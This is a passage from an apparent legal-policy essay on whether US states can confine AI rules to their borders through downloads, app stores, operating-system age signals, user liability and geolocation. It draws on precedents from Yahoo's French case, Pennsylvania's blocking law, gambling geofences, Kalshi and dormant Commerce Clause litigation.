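MaxMind's estimate for US states is 80%. If she tries her home broadband, her phone and the library's Wi-Fi, her chance of getting the file is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Errors on nearby networks may be related, which would lower the figure, but a VPN would raise it close to 100%. She can then use the model for years and give copies to friends. For a state rule to work at the download stage, every site with a copy would have to block the state. Meta names twelve companies that host or distribute Llama and says there are many others.

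Phone app stores are better placed than websites to enforce local rules, because most people install apps through them. An app with a small model inside has to pass the store's review, and the store has an account for each customer, often with a billing address. By October 2025, Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and stop minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. A store could similarly withhold an app in one state, though it would make some errors near the border. On a desktop computer, however, people can install programs from almost any website.

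### Checks in the operating system

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, puts an age check in the operating system, which a local model needs to run. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), from 2027 the operating system will ask for a child's age when a parent sets up the child's device, then tell apps the child's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over). The state can seek up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each child affected by an intentional one.

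AB 1043 could make California's chatbot law, SB 243, apply to more local apps. SB 243's duties toward minors cover users the operator "knows" are minors, and AB 1043 treats an app developer that receives an age signal as knowing the user's age bracket. A company selling a companion app that runs entirely on a phone could then no longer claim it didn't know a user was a minor. The app could show the law's three-hour reminders without sending any conversation to a server, as long as the user hadn't altered the app.

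The act is less likely to cover sites that distribute only model files. It defines an app store broadly enough to include a website that offers other people's applications for download, but it exempts sites that distribute plug-ins and other software that runs only inside a separate program. A model file runs only inside a program such as llama.cpp, so a site like Hugging Face could argue that it is exempt, though no court has ruled on this.

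The age signal is only as accurate as what the person setting up the device types in. System76, a company that makes Linux computers, predicted of users: "They can lie. They will lie." It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding to the New Age Verification* quotes that remark and describes how several open-source projects responded to California's act and similar proposals. (Linux is a free operating system that many groups publish in their own versions.)

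- Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, asked its lawyers to review the laws, while Ubuntu developers discussed a way to store the age bracket on the computer and share it with apps.
- Fedora's developers considered a similar local system, perhaps just a small file created during setup.
- The makers of Omarchy and Adenix refused to add age checks.
- MidnightBSD changed its license to exclude Californians, which its lead developer called a temporary measure.

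A check built into the standard version of Ubuntu or Fedora could appear on computers everywhere unless the developers limited it to certain places. They could do that more accurately than any website, because an operating system can use GPS or nearby Wi-Fi networks to determine which state the computer is in without sending its location to anyone. But AB 1043 requires operating systems to report the user's age, not to restrict what a model produces in California. And because Linux is open source, users could remove a location check or install a version without one.

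After months of complaints, California's legislature passed AB 1856, which would exempt qualifying open-source distributors from the duties on operating system providers. CyberInsider reports that the bill passed the state Senate 39–0 on August 26, 2026, and the Assembly 69–0 the next day. To qualify, according to Tom's Hardware, distributors must offer "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". MidnightBSD might fail that test if it kept excluding Californians, because its license gives them no permission at all. At the end of August the bill had not yet gone to Governor Gavin Newsom. EFF dropped its opposition because of the exemption and because legislators had abandoned a plan to extend the act to browsers and websites.

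The exemption may be broader than its supporters intended. Novaknown points out in *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) that it covers any entity that distributes a qualifying open-source operating system or application. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android. A court might well reject that reading, since it would leave the act with little effect.

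Even on a narrow reading, the exemption would create a gap for local models, because a chat program running on an exempt version of Linux could request the user's age bracket and receive no response. Relatively few children use Linux, so the gap matters little for AB 1043's purpose. It would matter more if a state tried to use operating systems to control what local models produce, because people who want to avoid the control could switch to Linux.

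Other states are copying the approach. Colorado enacted a similar law in June 2026 with the same maximum penalties (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The bill's hearing record lists Carl Richell, representing the "Open Source Community", as a supporter.

### Liability of the user

A state can most easily keep a rule within its borders by applying it to the user, because the user and the computer are both in the state. A law against making fake nudes of real people could cover a man in Duluth whether he used Grok or a downloaded model. Minnesota's ban instead covers whoever owns or controls nudification software and lets others access, download or use it. If the man keeps the software to himself, the ban probably doesn't apply to him.

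It is hard to find out what the user has done. If he posts a picture, the victim may see it, and the police can ask the website, which keeps logs, for his account details. The model keeps no log for anyone else to inspect, so if he never shares the picture, the police would probably learn of it only by searching his computer for some other reason. Holding users liable is therefore a much better way to punish people for spreading pictures than for making them in private.

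Holding the user responsible works poorly for laws that protect users from the AI itself. New York's 2026 law is meant to protect a 15-year-old from a chatbot that flatters her, so it would make no sense to fine her for talking to one. Illinois's therapy act applies to people who provide or advertise therapy to the public, so it doesn't cover a man who asks his own computer for advice about his divorce. For these laws, a state has to rely on parents or on whoever supplied the software.

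### How much the remainder matters

A state may accept that it can't control local models and still think its rule is worthwhile, because laws often work by making something inconvenient. Many of the people who made sexualized pictures with X's one-click editing tool were probably trying a button that appeared in front of them. Few would have bought a graphics card and learned to run an image model. A ban that stops most of these people prevents a lot of harm, even if some others get around it.

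The opposing view is that the people who move to local models are the ones a state most needs to stop. A stalker who wants hundreds of fake nudes of one woman has more reason to set up a local model than someone making a crude joke. Once he does, no filter blocks his requests and no company suspends his account or reports him. The state would then restrict casual users and lose sight of the dangerous ones.

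A simple calculation helps to separate the two claims. Suppose a rule makes everyone who was misusing a hosted tool either stop or move to a local model. Let m be the share who move, v the average harm that each person who stops had been doing, and d the extra harm that each person who moves does as a result of moving. The rule reduces total harm if

(1 − m)v > md

If 5% move, the rule makes things worse only if d is more than 19 times v. That depends on how much more harm the people who move do after they leave the hosted service. It isn't enough for them to be the worst offenders, because they were already doing harm on the hosted service.

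That extra harm could be large for child sexual abuse material, because a hosted provider's reports can lead the police to an offender. But xAI already bans such material everywhere and reports users involved with it, so these offenders have a strong reason to use a local model whatever Minnesota does. A state's rule would cause only some of the moves to local models, and the calculation should count only those.

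The argument is weaker for uses that a provider would allow if the state didn't forbid them. An adult in New York who skips the age check gets the restricted chatbot. If he downloads a local companion instead, he may also lose the referral to a crisis service. Whether this harm outweighs the law's benefits depends mainly on m, which nobody has measured but which will probably rise as local models become easier to install. If half of the affected users moved, the rule would do more harm than good whenever d exceeded v.

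## Laws that have required services to block by place

Courts and legislatures have required online services to treat people differently by place since at least 2000. Some laws and court orders expressly require geofencing, meaning that a service must block people in a territory or admit only people who are there. Other laws regulate what a service does for people in a territory without mentioning geolocation, but in effect they require the service to find out where its users are, unless it is willing to treat them all the same way.

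### The French order against Yahoo

In 2000, Yahoo's American auction site listed Nazi memorabilia, which was illegal to display in France. Two French groups sued, and on May 22 a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible" any access to those auctions. Yahoo replied that no technology could do this. Gomez then appointed three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

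The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) includes the experts' estimate that Yahoo could recognize about 70% of French users. The French association of internet providers told the experts that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. Its members served 87% of the people who went online from home, and multiplying the remaining 79.43% by 87% gives 69%. Many of the users Yahoo could not recognize used AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia.

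Two of the experts proposed asking everyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, which they thought would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. Reaching that rate would have required about two-thirds of the unidentified French users to answer honestly. Cerf disagreed, pointing out that users could lie and that people all over the world would have to answer a question that only a French court wanted asked.

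Gomez rejected Yahoo's claim that it couldn't tell which visitors were French, because it was already showing them advertisements in French. He added that Yahoo could also refuse to let buyers have Nazi objects delivered to France. On November 20 he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day of delay. The order required Yahoo to make access impossible, but he accepted that measures about 90% effective could satisfy it. He also suggested that Yahoo ban Nazi objects for everyone, as it already did with human organs and live animals.

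According to case documents that EFF collected, a US district court refused in November 2001 to enforce the order against speech that was legal in the United States. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2004, but only because the American courts lacked jurisdiction over the French groups.

### Pennsylvania's blocking law

Pennsylvania's Internet Child Pornography Act of 2002 required internet service providers, the companies that connect people to the internet, to disable access to illegal images anywhere on the web once the state's attorney general notified them. Because Pennsylvania had authority only over access within the state, providers had to either separate their customers there from everyone else or block the material for all of them, though the act did not explicitly require blocking by place.

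AOL and WorldCom could not limit their blocks to customers in Pennsylvania. AOL told the state that it was "technologically incapable" of doing so, and its blocks applied to its whole global network, according to the federal district court's findings in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (E.D. Pa. 2004). WorldCom's blocks covered all its customers in the United States and Canada. Both companies presumably had their subscribers' billing addresses, but their filtering equipment worked on the network as a whole and did not use those addresses.

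The blocks also hit the wrong websites. A provider could choose among three kinds of filter:

- **By numeric address:** this was easy, but web hosts often put thousands of unrelated sites on one address, and the filter blocked all of them.
- **By domain name:** this spared the other sites on the address, but blocked every page under the name, including all the personal pages on a large hosting service.
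- **By exact page:** this would have blocked only the illegal page, but no provider was able to do it across its whole network.

The attorney general's notices covered about 376 distinct web addresses. When providers complied with some of the notices, they also blocked about 1,190,000 innocent sites, plus more than 500,000 at Terra.es, a Spanish hosting service. Even without the Terra.es sites, that is more than 3,000 innocent sites for each address the state wanted blocked. Both sides in the case agreed that the data behind these figures were approximate. One of the innocent sites belonged to a community center in rural Pennsylvania, whose volunteer webmaster spent days looking for a technical fault before she learned of the block.

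The court struck down the act in 2004 for violating the First Amendment and, given how the internet then worked, the dormant Commerce Clause. It found little evidence that the act had reduced child pornography. Asking web hosts to delete the images had worked much better. State agents did this in more than 70 cases, and the host removed the material every time. That method works for images that are illegal nearly everywhere, but a host in Spain would have no reason to delete something that only Pennsylvania prohibited.

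A hosted AI provider is in a better position than AOL was. It produces the output itself, so it can withhold one picture without blocking thousands of other people's websites. It can also attach a location to each request.

### How a betting site checks where someone is

States have taken territorial separation furthest in online gambling. A licensed operator may take bets only from people inside the state, and regulators specify in detail how it must check their location. Pennsylvania, which had failed to confine its blocking law in 2002, now has some of the most detailed rules. The steps below combine the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Geolocation* standards with the Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Geolocation and Remote Access* rules.

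1. **Collecting signals.** When the bettor logs in or makes a first bet, the operator's software locates the device. Pennsylvania makes operators disregard the IP address for phones on mobile networks, and they can't use it as the main evidence for any other connection.
2. **Looking for tricks.** The software must detect and block proxies, apps that fake a location, and remote-desktop programs, through which someone in Ohio could operate a computer in Pittsburgh. It also refuses phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions.
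3. **Comparing the position with a map.** Every reading has a margin of error, which engineers draw as a circle around the estimated position. The bettor passes only if the whole circle is inside the state and clear of any buffer zone along the border.
4. **Allowing or refusing the bet.** In Pennsylvania, someone who fails the check can still use other parts of the account but can't bet.
5. **Checking again.** On a fixed connection, the software repeats the check at least every 20 minutes, or every 5 minutes within a mile of the border. On a mobile connection, Maine bases the interval on how soon the bettor could reach the border at 65 miles per hour, up to a maximum of 20 minutes. Someone 13 miles away needs a new check after 12 minutes.
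6. **Dealing with a lost signal.** In Maine, if a bettor on a fixed connection disappears in the middle of a session, the operator may try five more times in five minutes. If it still can't find the bettor, it must stop taking bets.

GeoComply, which does these checks for many operators, combines data from Wi-Fi, GPS, cell towers, Bluetooth and IP addresses, and says it runs more than 350 tests before approving a bet. One of its executives told Vermont legislators that over 80% of New York's online betting traffic came from within ten miles of the state's border (Pappas, 2023, *Testimony of John A. Pappas*). An IP lookup could easily put those people in the wrong state.

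The checks are good enough that some people travel to pass them. Pappas reported more than 300 cases in which GeoComply refused someone in Vermont who soon afterwards placed a bet from New York. GeoComply could count only people who used licensed sites, so this figure leaves out Vermonters who went to illegal offshore sites instead. Pappas estimated that they placed tens of thousands of bets there.

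### What the checks cost and how often they fail

The best evidence on failures is about people the software wrongly turned away. When New Jersey began online gambling in late 2013, about 10% of players who were really in the state failed the check. Grove (2014), in *NJ iGaming Geolocation Success Rate at 95%, Says GeoComply CEO Anna Sainsbury*, reports that the figure had fallen to 3–5% by January. At the time, the rules excluded mobile internet connections, and some operators gave free Wi-Fi adapters to players whose old computers had none. GeoComply (2023) later advertised a pass rate of over 98%.

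The company reported these figures itself, and a pass rate doesn't show how many people outside the state got in. An operator that checked no one would have a 100% pass rate. Letting in people outside the state matters more for enforcing a ban than turning away people inside it, and it is much harder to count because a bet from someone who has successfully faked their location looks like any other.

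Prices are also uncertain. Dorson (2025), in *Cost Of Geofencing Isn’t In The Fence*, quotes an industry expert who assumed a price of one cent per check and 11 checks per user each month. For 5 million users, that comes to $550,000 a month, or $6.6 million a year. Another source told her that gambling companies pay about $1 per customer each month, which would be $60 million a year for the same number of users. The number of places a company geofences makes little difference to the cost, because suppliers mostly charge by the check.

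### A cheap geofence and a strict one

The company in Dorson's example was Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a team winning a game. Kalshi regards these as financial contracts governed by federal law, but several states consider them unlicensed sports betting and have gone to court to stop them.

Kalshi's attempts to obey Nevada's courts are the closest thing to an experiment on different ways of blocking by place. After a Nevada court banned its sports contracts in March 2026, Kalshi first blocked customers who had given a Nevada address when they signed up. The gambling news site InGame reported that visitors from other states could therefore still trade in Las Vegas. Kalshi used the same method in Michigan, and InGame noted that it could also block Michigan residents who were traveling elsewhere. The bans concerned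 where people were, which even an accurate home address doesn't show.

In May the Nevada court ordered Kalshi to geofence the state, and the company built its own system using IP addresses. DeFi Rate's *Michigan Judge Blocks Kalshi Sports Contracts, Orders Geolocation Controls* reports that the system cost about $190,000, although Kalshi had earlier argued in federal court that a geofence might cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be right, because they are for very different systems. InGame reported that Nevada's lawyers told the court that state investigators had bought contracts without even using a VPN, and that Kalshi had tested the system on "family and friends". Kalshi agreed to switch to an outside location company by August 12.

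A Washington judge then required Kalshi to set up a preliminary geofence by August 19 and a full geofence two weeks later, according to OPB's *Kalshi ordered to sharply curtail operations in Washington state* (2026). In November, a Louisiana judge ordered 31 entities to geofence the state, according to EconoTimes' *Louisiana Order Requires 31 Event-Contract Entities to Geofence State* (2026).

Meanwhile, the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, was demanding the opposite. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*, reported on November 7 that the agency had given exchanges 30 days to stop restricting access by state or explain themselves. Later that month a federal judge in New Mexico barred Kalshi's sports contracts on the lands of four tribes, according to ReadWrite's *Judge orders Kalshi to geofence four New Mexico tribes* (2026).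 An exchange could keep people in Louisiana out and still give every state equal access only by dropping the disputed contracts nationwide. If Congress or a federal agency required AI companies to offer the same model in every state, tailoring a model to comply with one state's law would violate the federal requirement.

### Google's search results in Europe

European law has set a lower standard than gambling regulators have. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their own name. In 2015 CNIL, the French privacy regulator, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions. It later offered to hide them from anyone who appeared to be in the same country as the person who had requested the removal, whichever version they used. CNIL thought this was insufficient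 and fined Google €100,000.

The EU's highest court sided largely with Google in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019). It held that EU law does not require a search engine to remove links worldwide, noting that many countries don't recognize a right to have links removed or balance it differently against access to information. Google still had to remove the links for all the member states, and use measures that prevent or "at the very least, seriously discourage" people there from finding them. During the case, Google had begun sending users to the version of its search engine for the country they seemed to be in, even if they typed another version's address. The court left French judges to decide whether that was enough.

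A simple IP lookup can realistically meet this standard. A determined user can get around it with a VPN, but most people searching for a neighbor's name won't bother. Removing links throughout the EU also makes many location errors harmless, because a French user whom Google mistakenly places in Germany gets the same results.

In the same ruling, the court said that national authorities could still order removal worldwide after weighing privacy against freedom of information, and that the EU could pass a law requiring it.

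### Age checks and VPN users

American laws on adult websites have made geolocation common without requiring it. By the summer of 2026, 26 states had enacted laws requiring age checks for sexual material harmful to minors, and eight more had bills pending, according to Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). These laws mostly cover sites and apps with a substantial share of such material. A site could comply by checking every visitor's age, but if it wants to check only the visitors it has to, it must work out who is in one of the 26 states.

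As more states pass similar laws, some location errors stop mattering, as they did for Google in Europe. If a lookup wrongly places a visitor in a neighboring state, the visitor still gets an age check if both states require one. The same could happen with chatbots. Mayer Brown lists Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that have introduced or enacted age-check rules for them. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Act, would require "reasonable age verification" for AI companions nationwide, but it had not become law as of the update.

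People can use VPNs to get around a state's age check, and legislators have started to address this. Utah's law depends on where a visitor physically is, so it may cover someone in Utah whose VPN makes them appear to be in Oslo. A site can't tell which VPN users are in Utah, so to be safe it would have to check the age of all VPN users, wherever they are, or block them all.

Pennsylvania's gambling standards address VPN users more directly by requiring operators to block proxies. This is less of a burden for gambling than for adult sites, because an honest bettor can turn off the VPN, let the app read the phone's location and keep betting. Someone visiting an adult site is much less likely to share an exact location, and may be using the VPN to avoid being identified.

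### What carries over to a chatbot

The five kinds of requirement differ most in how much error they allow, who bears the consequences of the errors, and what the service already knew about its users.

| Requirement | Blocking by place | Standard | Who bears the cost of error | Did the service know its users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French order against Yahoo | Express | Total on paper, about 90% in practice | Yahoo, and users asked to declare their nationality | Mainly those who bought something |
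| Pennsylvania's 2002 act | In effect | Disable access | Innocent websites and their readers | Yes, but the filters didn't use the information |
| Licensed gambling | Express | "Reasonably detect" location in Maine, detailed procedures in Pennsylvania | Mostly bettors who are wrongly refused | Yes |
| EU delisting | In effect | Prevent or seriously discourage access | People whose links remain visible | Often not |
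| Age checks on adult sites | In effect | In Utah, the visitor's true location | Visitors wrongly checked, and sites that miss someone | Usually not |

Minnesota's nudification ban imposes strict liability, which is closer to the French order's wording than to the European standard, so a service that mistakes a user's location may have no defense even if it was careful. The law professors Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* that states can fairly expect online services to sort users by state "so long as the law requires only reasonable attempts at geolocation". On that view, the experience with gambling and with Google supports a chatbot law that excuses reasonable mistakes, but gives much less support to one that punishes every mistake.

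The consequences of errors are harder to compare. Gambling operators refuse everyone who can't prove they are inside the state, so an operator that is unsure where someone is loses a bet. A company that enforced Minnesota's ban as strictly would have to refuse everyone who couldn't prove they were outside the state, and users across the country would lose a lawful tool unless they shared their exact location.

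Gambling companies also verify their customers' identities and take payments from them, and people who want to bet will install an app and leave location tracking on. Many chatbot users pay nothing and would probably switch to a competitor that asked for less. AI companies have addresses for paying customers, but Kalshi's first attempts in Nevada and Michigan show that these may not help much.

Gambling operators let people browse freely and require a location only for a bet, an approach that would also work well for some AI rules. An AI company could ask for a location only when a user wants to edit a photo. If Minnesotans are 1.7% of a service's users and request 100,000 edits a day, users nationwide request about 5.9 million. At a cent per check, checking every edit would cost roughly $59,000 a day, or $21 million a year, and less if each check remained valid for 20 minutes. Waiting for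 a specific request would not work for New York's ban on flattering minors, because the ban applies to every message. The company would need the user's location before the chatbot's first reply and again whenever the user might have crossed the state line.

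## When a state's internet law reaches too far: the court cases

A company that doesn't want to sort its users by state can ask a federal court to strike down the law instead. xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota relies only on free speech. Another common objection, brought under the dormant Commerce Clause, is that one state is in effect making rules for the other forty-nine. The outcome of these challenges has mostly depended on whether a service can tell which of its users are in the state.

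### What the doctrine forbids

The Constitution doesn't spell out this doctrine, so the courts have worked out for themselves how it limits the states. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2018 that the doctrine can "no longer be rationally justified".

A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, which usually means it may not favor its own companies over those from elsewhere. A law that let only Minnesota companies sell image tools to Minnesotans would almost certainly be struck down. Few internet laws discriminate so openly, so challengers normally need another argument.

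Pike balancing, named after a case from 1970, applies to laws that treat local and outside companies alike. A court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "clearly" favors the state, because a law survives if its burden only slightly exceeds its benefits. Judges have often said they are bad at this kind of weighing, which can require them to compare the safety of children with the cost of rewriting software.

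Extraterritoriality is the objection that a state's law controls conduct outside its borders. It comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases of the 1980s about alcohol. New York made distillers promise to charge wholesalers there no more than their lowest price in any other state, and Connecticut made beer shippers promise something similar about neighboring states. A brewer therefore had to consider its Connecticut price before cutting its price in Massachusetts. The Court struck down both laws. In the Connecticut case, *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), it added that a state may not adopt a law whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond its borders.

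That sentence would invalidate many ordinary laws if read literally. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that McDonald's writes different franchise contracts for different states, and does much of that work at its headquarters. Many judges have therefore confined *Healy* to laws about prices. But companies challenging internet laws have relied on the broader wording, and in 1997 a judge in New York accepted it.

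### The internet without borders

New York had made it a crime to use a computer to send minors sexual material that was "harmful to minors". Librarians, booksellers and civil liberties groups sued, and in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997) federal district judge Loretta Preska blocked the law. Her reasoning went as follows:

1. The law covered messages that crossed state lines. Its text had no geographic limit, and its supporters had cited a man in Seattle who wrote sexual messages to a 13-year-old girl in New York.
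2. People who published online could not tell where their readers were. Internet addresses gave few clues to location, and those clues could mislead. While the plaintiffs' expert was demonstrating email in the New York courtroom, she received a message from a colleague who thought she was in Cincinnati.
3. Publishers could not keep New Yorkers out either, because anyone could open a web page or join a mailing list.
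4. New York was therefore regulating conduct that had nothing to do with New York. An artist in California who put a nude online for a buyer in Oregon would risk prosecution. Under *Healy*, Preska held, this was enough to invalidate the law.
5. The law also failed Pike balancing. It could not reach foreign websites, and other New York laws already covered child pornography and the luring of children. Against these small benefits, people all over the country were removing lawful material out of fear.
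6. States would impose conflicting duties. Georgia had banned false identities online, while Oklahoma had passed a law like New York's. Even identical laws could conflict in practice, because a play that won prizes in New York had caused an outcry in North Carolina. A publisher would have to obey "the state with the most stringent standard" or say nothing.

Preska concluded that only Congress could regulate this kind of communication. She compared the internet to railroads and highways, where the Supreme Court had struck down state limits on the length of trains and an Illinois rule on the shape of truck mudguards. A trucker could at least change the mudguards at the state line, she wrote, while someone posting online could not adapt to each state's rules or avoid a particular state.

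Much of this reasoning depends on the second and third steps, which are claims about technology. If a website can identify New Yorkers and treat them differently, a New York rule doesn't have to govern a sale between California and Oregon, and the publisher no longer has to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. These claims were already becoming outdated by 2000, when the French court's experts found that Yahoo could recognize most French users.

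The finding that the law did little good doesn't depend on how well geolocation works. An investigator for the state had spent more than 600 hours on online crime and found only two possible cases that other laws didn't cover, neither of which led to a prosecution.

In the ACLU's *New York Judge Prohibits State Regulation of Internet*, Chris Hansen, one of the winning lawyers, said that states had begun to regulate the internet business itself and that the decision "ought to stop that trend in its tracks". Federal appeals courts followed Preska's reasoning in 1999 (the Tenth Circuit), 2003 (the Second Circuit, in a case from Vermont) and 2004 (the Fourth Circuit), but Goldsmith and Volokh note that these courts mostly applied it to laws on sexual material harmful to minors. As late as 2017, a federal judge in California used it as one reason to strike down a ban on publishing legislators'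 home addresses. One of the two professors represented the blogger who won that case, though he now wants to narrow the doctrine.

Two of the same appeals courts soon upheld other internet laws, in cases where businesses already had the information about customers' locations that Preska thought nobody could get. In 2007 the Second Circuit allowed Connecticut to regulate gift cards sold online, partly because sellers could identify Connecticut customers by their billing addresses. In 2008 the Tenth Circuit upheld Kansas's limits on online payday loans, since a lender would generally know whether part of the deal was in Kansas.

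### When the ability to tailor helped the state

CNN, which is based in Georgia, put news videos on its website without captions. A group representing deaf people sued under California's Disabled Persons Act, and CNN replied that California was trying to control a national website. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. It said CNN "could enable a captioning option for California visitors to its site" and leave the rest of the site unchanged, according to Goldsmith and Volokh, who quote the decision. The judges noted that CNN already showed different home pages in different countries and had not explained why it couldn't do the same for California.

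The comparison with countries is weaker than the court assumed, because location lookups are much less reliable for states than for countries. The errors would do little harm in this case, since a viewer in Reno whom CNN mistook for a Californian could leave the captions off. But a person who loses a lawful tool because a website puts them in the wrong state can't fix the problem so easily.

The ruling also decided less than people often suggest. In *Greater L.A. Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), CNN asked to have the case thrown out at the start, so the group had to show only that its claims had "minimal merit". The judges accepted the group's evidence as true for that purpose and wrote that CNN could still win later on any constitutional argument that depended on facts. Those facts would surely have included the cost and accuracy of sorting visitors by state. Goldsmith and Volokh list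 the decision as upholding the California statute, which somewhat overstates what the court decided.

The Sixth Circuit's *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021) concerned Kentucky merchants whom the state's attorney general investigated during the pandemic for charging excessive prices on Amazon. The merchants could not treat buyers in different states differently, because Amazon required each seller to set one national price and didn't let sellers withhold goods from particular states. A merchant who cut the price of face masks to comply with Kentucky's law therefore had to cut it for buyers in Ohio too.

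A district judge thought this made the law extraterritorial and blocked its enforcement against sales on Amazon. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision because Amazon could have allowed different prices in different states. The law firm Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Remands Price Gouging Case Allows Kentucky AG to Resume Investigations* quotes the court's view that any effect on other states' commerce "is not the law's direct or inevitable result". The merchants had a reasonable complaint, since they had no control over Amazon's design. But if the court had accepted it, a large platform could weaken state laws by offering its sellers no local options. A small company that builds a chatbot on another firm's API could be in the same position as the merchants.

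The case was fairly easy for Kentucky in other respects, because the attorney general was pursuing only sellers based in the state, and only for sales to Kentuckians. The decision addressed only extraterritoriality, so it didn't settle whether the law would pass Pike balancing.

In a related case, *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), South Dakota wanted online retailers to collect its sales tax even if they had no shop or warehouse in the state. A 1992 Supreme Court decision had forbidden this, but the Court overruled it. The Court recognized that a retailer might have to deal with thousands of tax jurisdictions, which could be hard on small businesses, but it expected affordable software to help.

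South Dakota had also limited the burden. It gave some protection to merchants who sold little in the state, and it paid for tax software that retailers could use without being liable for the results in an audit. A state that wanted to regulate online services could similarly name an approved location service and excuse any company that relied on it. The Court still sent South Dakota's case back for the lower courts to apply Pike balancing.

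*Wayfair* is weaker support for geolocation than it first appears, because a retailer that delivers a sofa already has the customer's address and needs software only to calculate the tax. A website with anonymous visitors has to estimate where they are before it can apply any state's rule.

### A test based on geolocation

Goldsmith and Volokh draw on these cases to argue that the validity of a state's internet law should generally depend on how reliably and cheaply a service can locate its users. In their view, judges should stop assuming that this is harder for websites than for ordinary businesses. Judges should consider how a company already uses location to make money, and should give no weight to its preference for running one national service. They also shouldn't strike down a law just because geolocation is sometimes wrong.

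The effect on Pike balancing can be written down. Suppose a company can tailor its service to a state at cost T, apply the state's rule to everyone at cost U, or leave the state at cost W, where each figure includes what users lose. If it picks the cheapest course, the law's burden is

min(T, U, W)

In *Pataki*, publishers could not tailor their material for New York, so they had to either follow New York's law everywhere or take the material offline for everyone. Both options affected people across the country. A company that can tailor faces a burden of at most T, the cost of tailoring, however expensive the other two options are.

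The argument works only if T is small, and T includes the cost of mistakes. A company that can look up users' locations cheaply may still face large penalties for every user it misses. Goldsmith and Volokh's condition that the law demand only reasonable efforts is therefore important. If a law punishes every miss, a careful company may find it cheaper to apply the rule everywhere, and the law then has much the same effect as New York's did in 1997.

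They also want laws to depend on a person's location rather than their residence. They criticize a Florida social media law for protecting people who "reside" or are "domiciled" in the state. Domicile depends partly on whether someone intends to stay, which platforms cannot look up.

Goldsmith and Volokh's argument is strongest when a law affects only people inside the state. They imagine SafeBook, a social network in Kansas that keeps people with criminal records away from pages for children, and a Wisconsin law that forbids such discrimination. If the law covers only conversations between people in Wisconsin, SafeBook can keep its policy everywhere else. If the law also requires SafeBook to let Wisconsin users talk to people in Iowa, the Iowans get a different service because of a law their legislature never passed. Goldsmith and Volokh call this a harder case but think the law is probably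 still valid.

Suppose North Carolina then requires SafeBook to exclude the same people. SafeBook can't obey both states when a Wisconsin user wants to talk to a North Carolinian. Goldsmith and Volokh accept that Pike balancing might stop one of the laws from applying in that case, but they don't think the mere possibility of a conflict should invalidate either law in advance.

Much of their evidence that geolocation works comes from advertising, pricing and fraud detection. These uses show the technology is cheap and common, but they tolerate a lot of error. An advertiser that shows a Minnesota coupon to someone in Wisconsin wastes very little money, while a company that shows someone in Minnesota a picture only Wisconsin allows may have broken the law.

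### The case against sorting by state

In *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, the law professor David Post (2023) rejects the whole approach and argues that working out what each place's law requires is much harder than locating users. Besides the states, the country has nearly 39,000 county, city and township governments, many of which can make their own rules. In his example, someone in Bethesda, Maryland, posts a job notice that sets pay by "age and experience" and turns away Scientologists, and a user in Petaluma, California, wants to read it. The platform can use geolocation to identify which two sets of laws to consult, but it still has to work out whether it may show the notice.

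Post also thinks geolocation increases the burden on websites, contrary to Goldsmith and Volokh. In 1997 a website in Kansas could ignore New York's indecency law because the court had struck it down. If geolocation makes such laws valid, the same website has to obey the laws of New York, Tennessee, Texas and every other state, or pay to block their residents.

Both sides can be right, because one is measuring the burden of each law and the other the total burden. Suppose applying a rule nationwide costs a company $10 million, so courts strike down every such state law and the company pays nothing. Geolocation then cuts the cost to $200,000 per state, and courts uphold the laws of 30 states. Each law is now far less burdensome, but the company pays $6 million instead of nothing.

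Under *Pike* balancing, judges normally consider one law at a time, which favors Goldsmith and Volokh's position. Post's position had some support from *Healy*, in which the Court told judges to consider what would happen if "many or every" state passed a similar law. But that instruction was part of the extraterritoriality test, which the Supreme Court would soon cut back.

Post's best argument is about small websites. A lemonade stand in Massachusetts has to follow Connecticut law only if it decides to sell there. A website selling the same lemonade is available everywhere from its first day, so its owner has to spend money to avoid doing business in Connecticut. Post calls this "pay-not-to-play". Dreamwidth faced a similar problem when it blocked users in Mississippi to avoid a law it couldn't afford to follow. The argument is much weaker for a company that advertises nationwide and takes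 payments from every state. A legislature can also address part of the problem by exempting small services.

He is less convincing when he compares SafeBook to Disney World. He says Disney World doesn't have to follow Wisconsin law for visitors from Wisconsin, even if it can recognize them by their hats. But those visitors have traveled to Florida, while someone who uses SafeBook at home in Milwaukee is still in Wisconsin, and any harm the service causes will probably happen there.

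### What the pork case changed

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Producers had argued that California was controlling farms in other states and that the law's costs exceeded its benefits.

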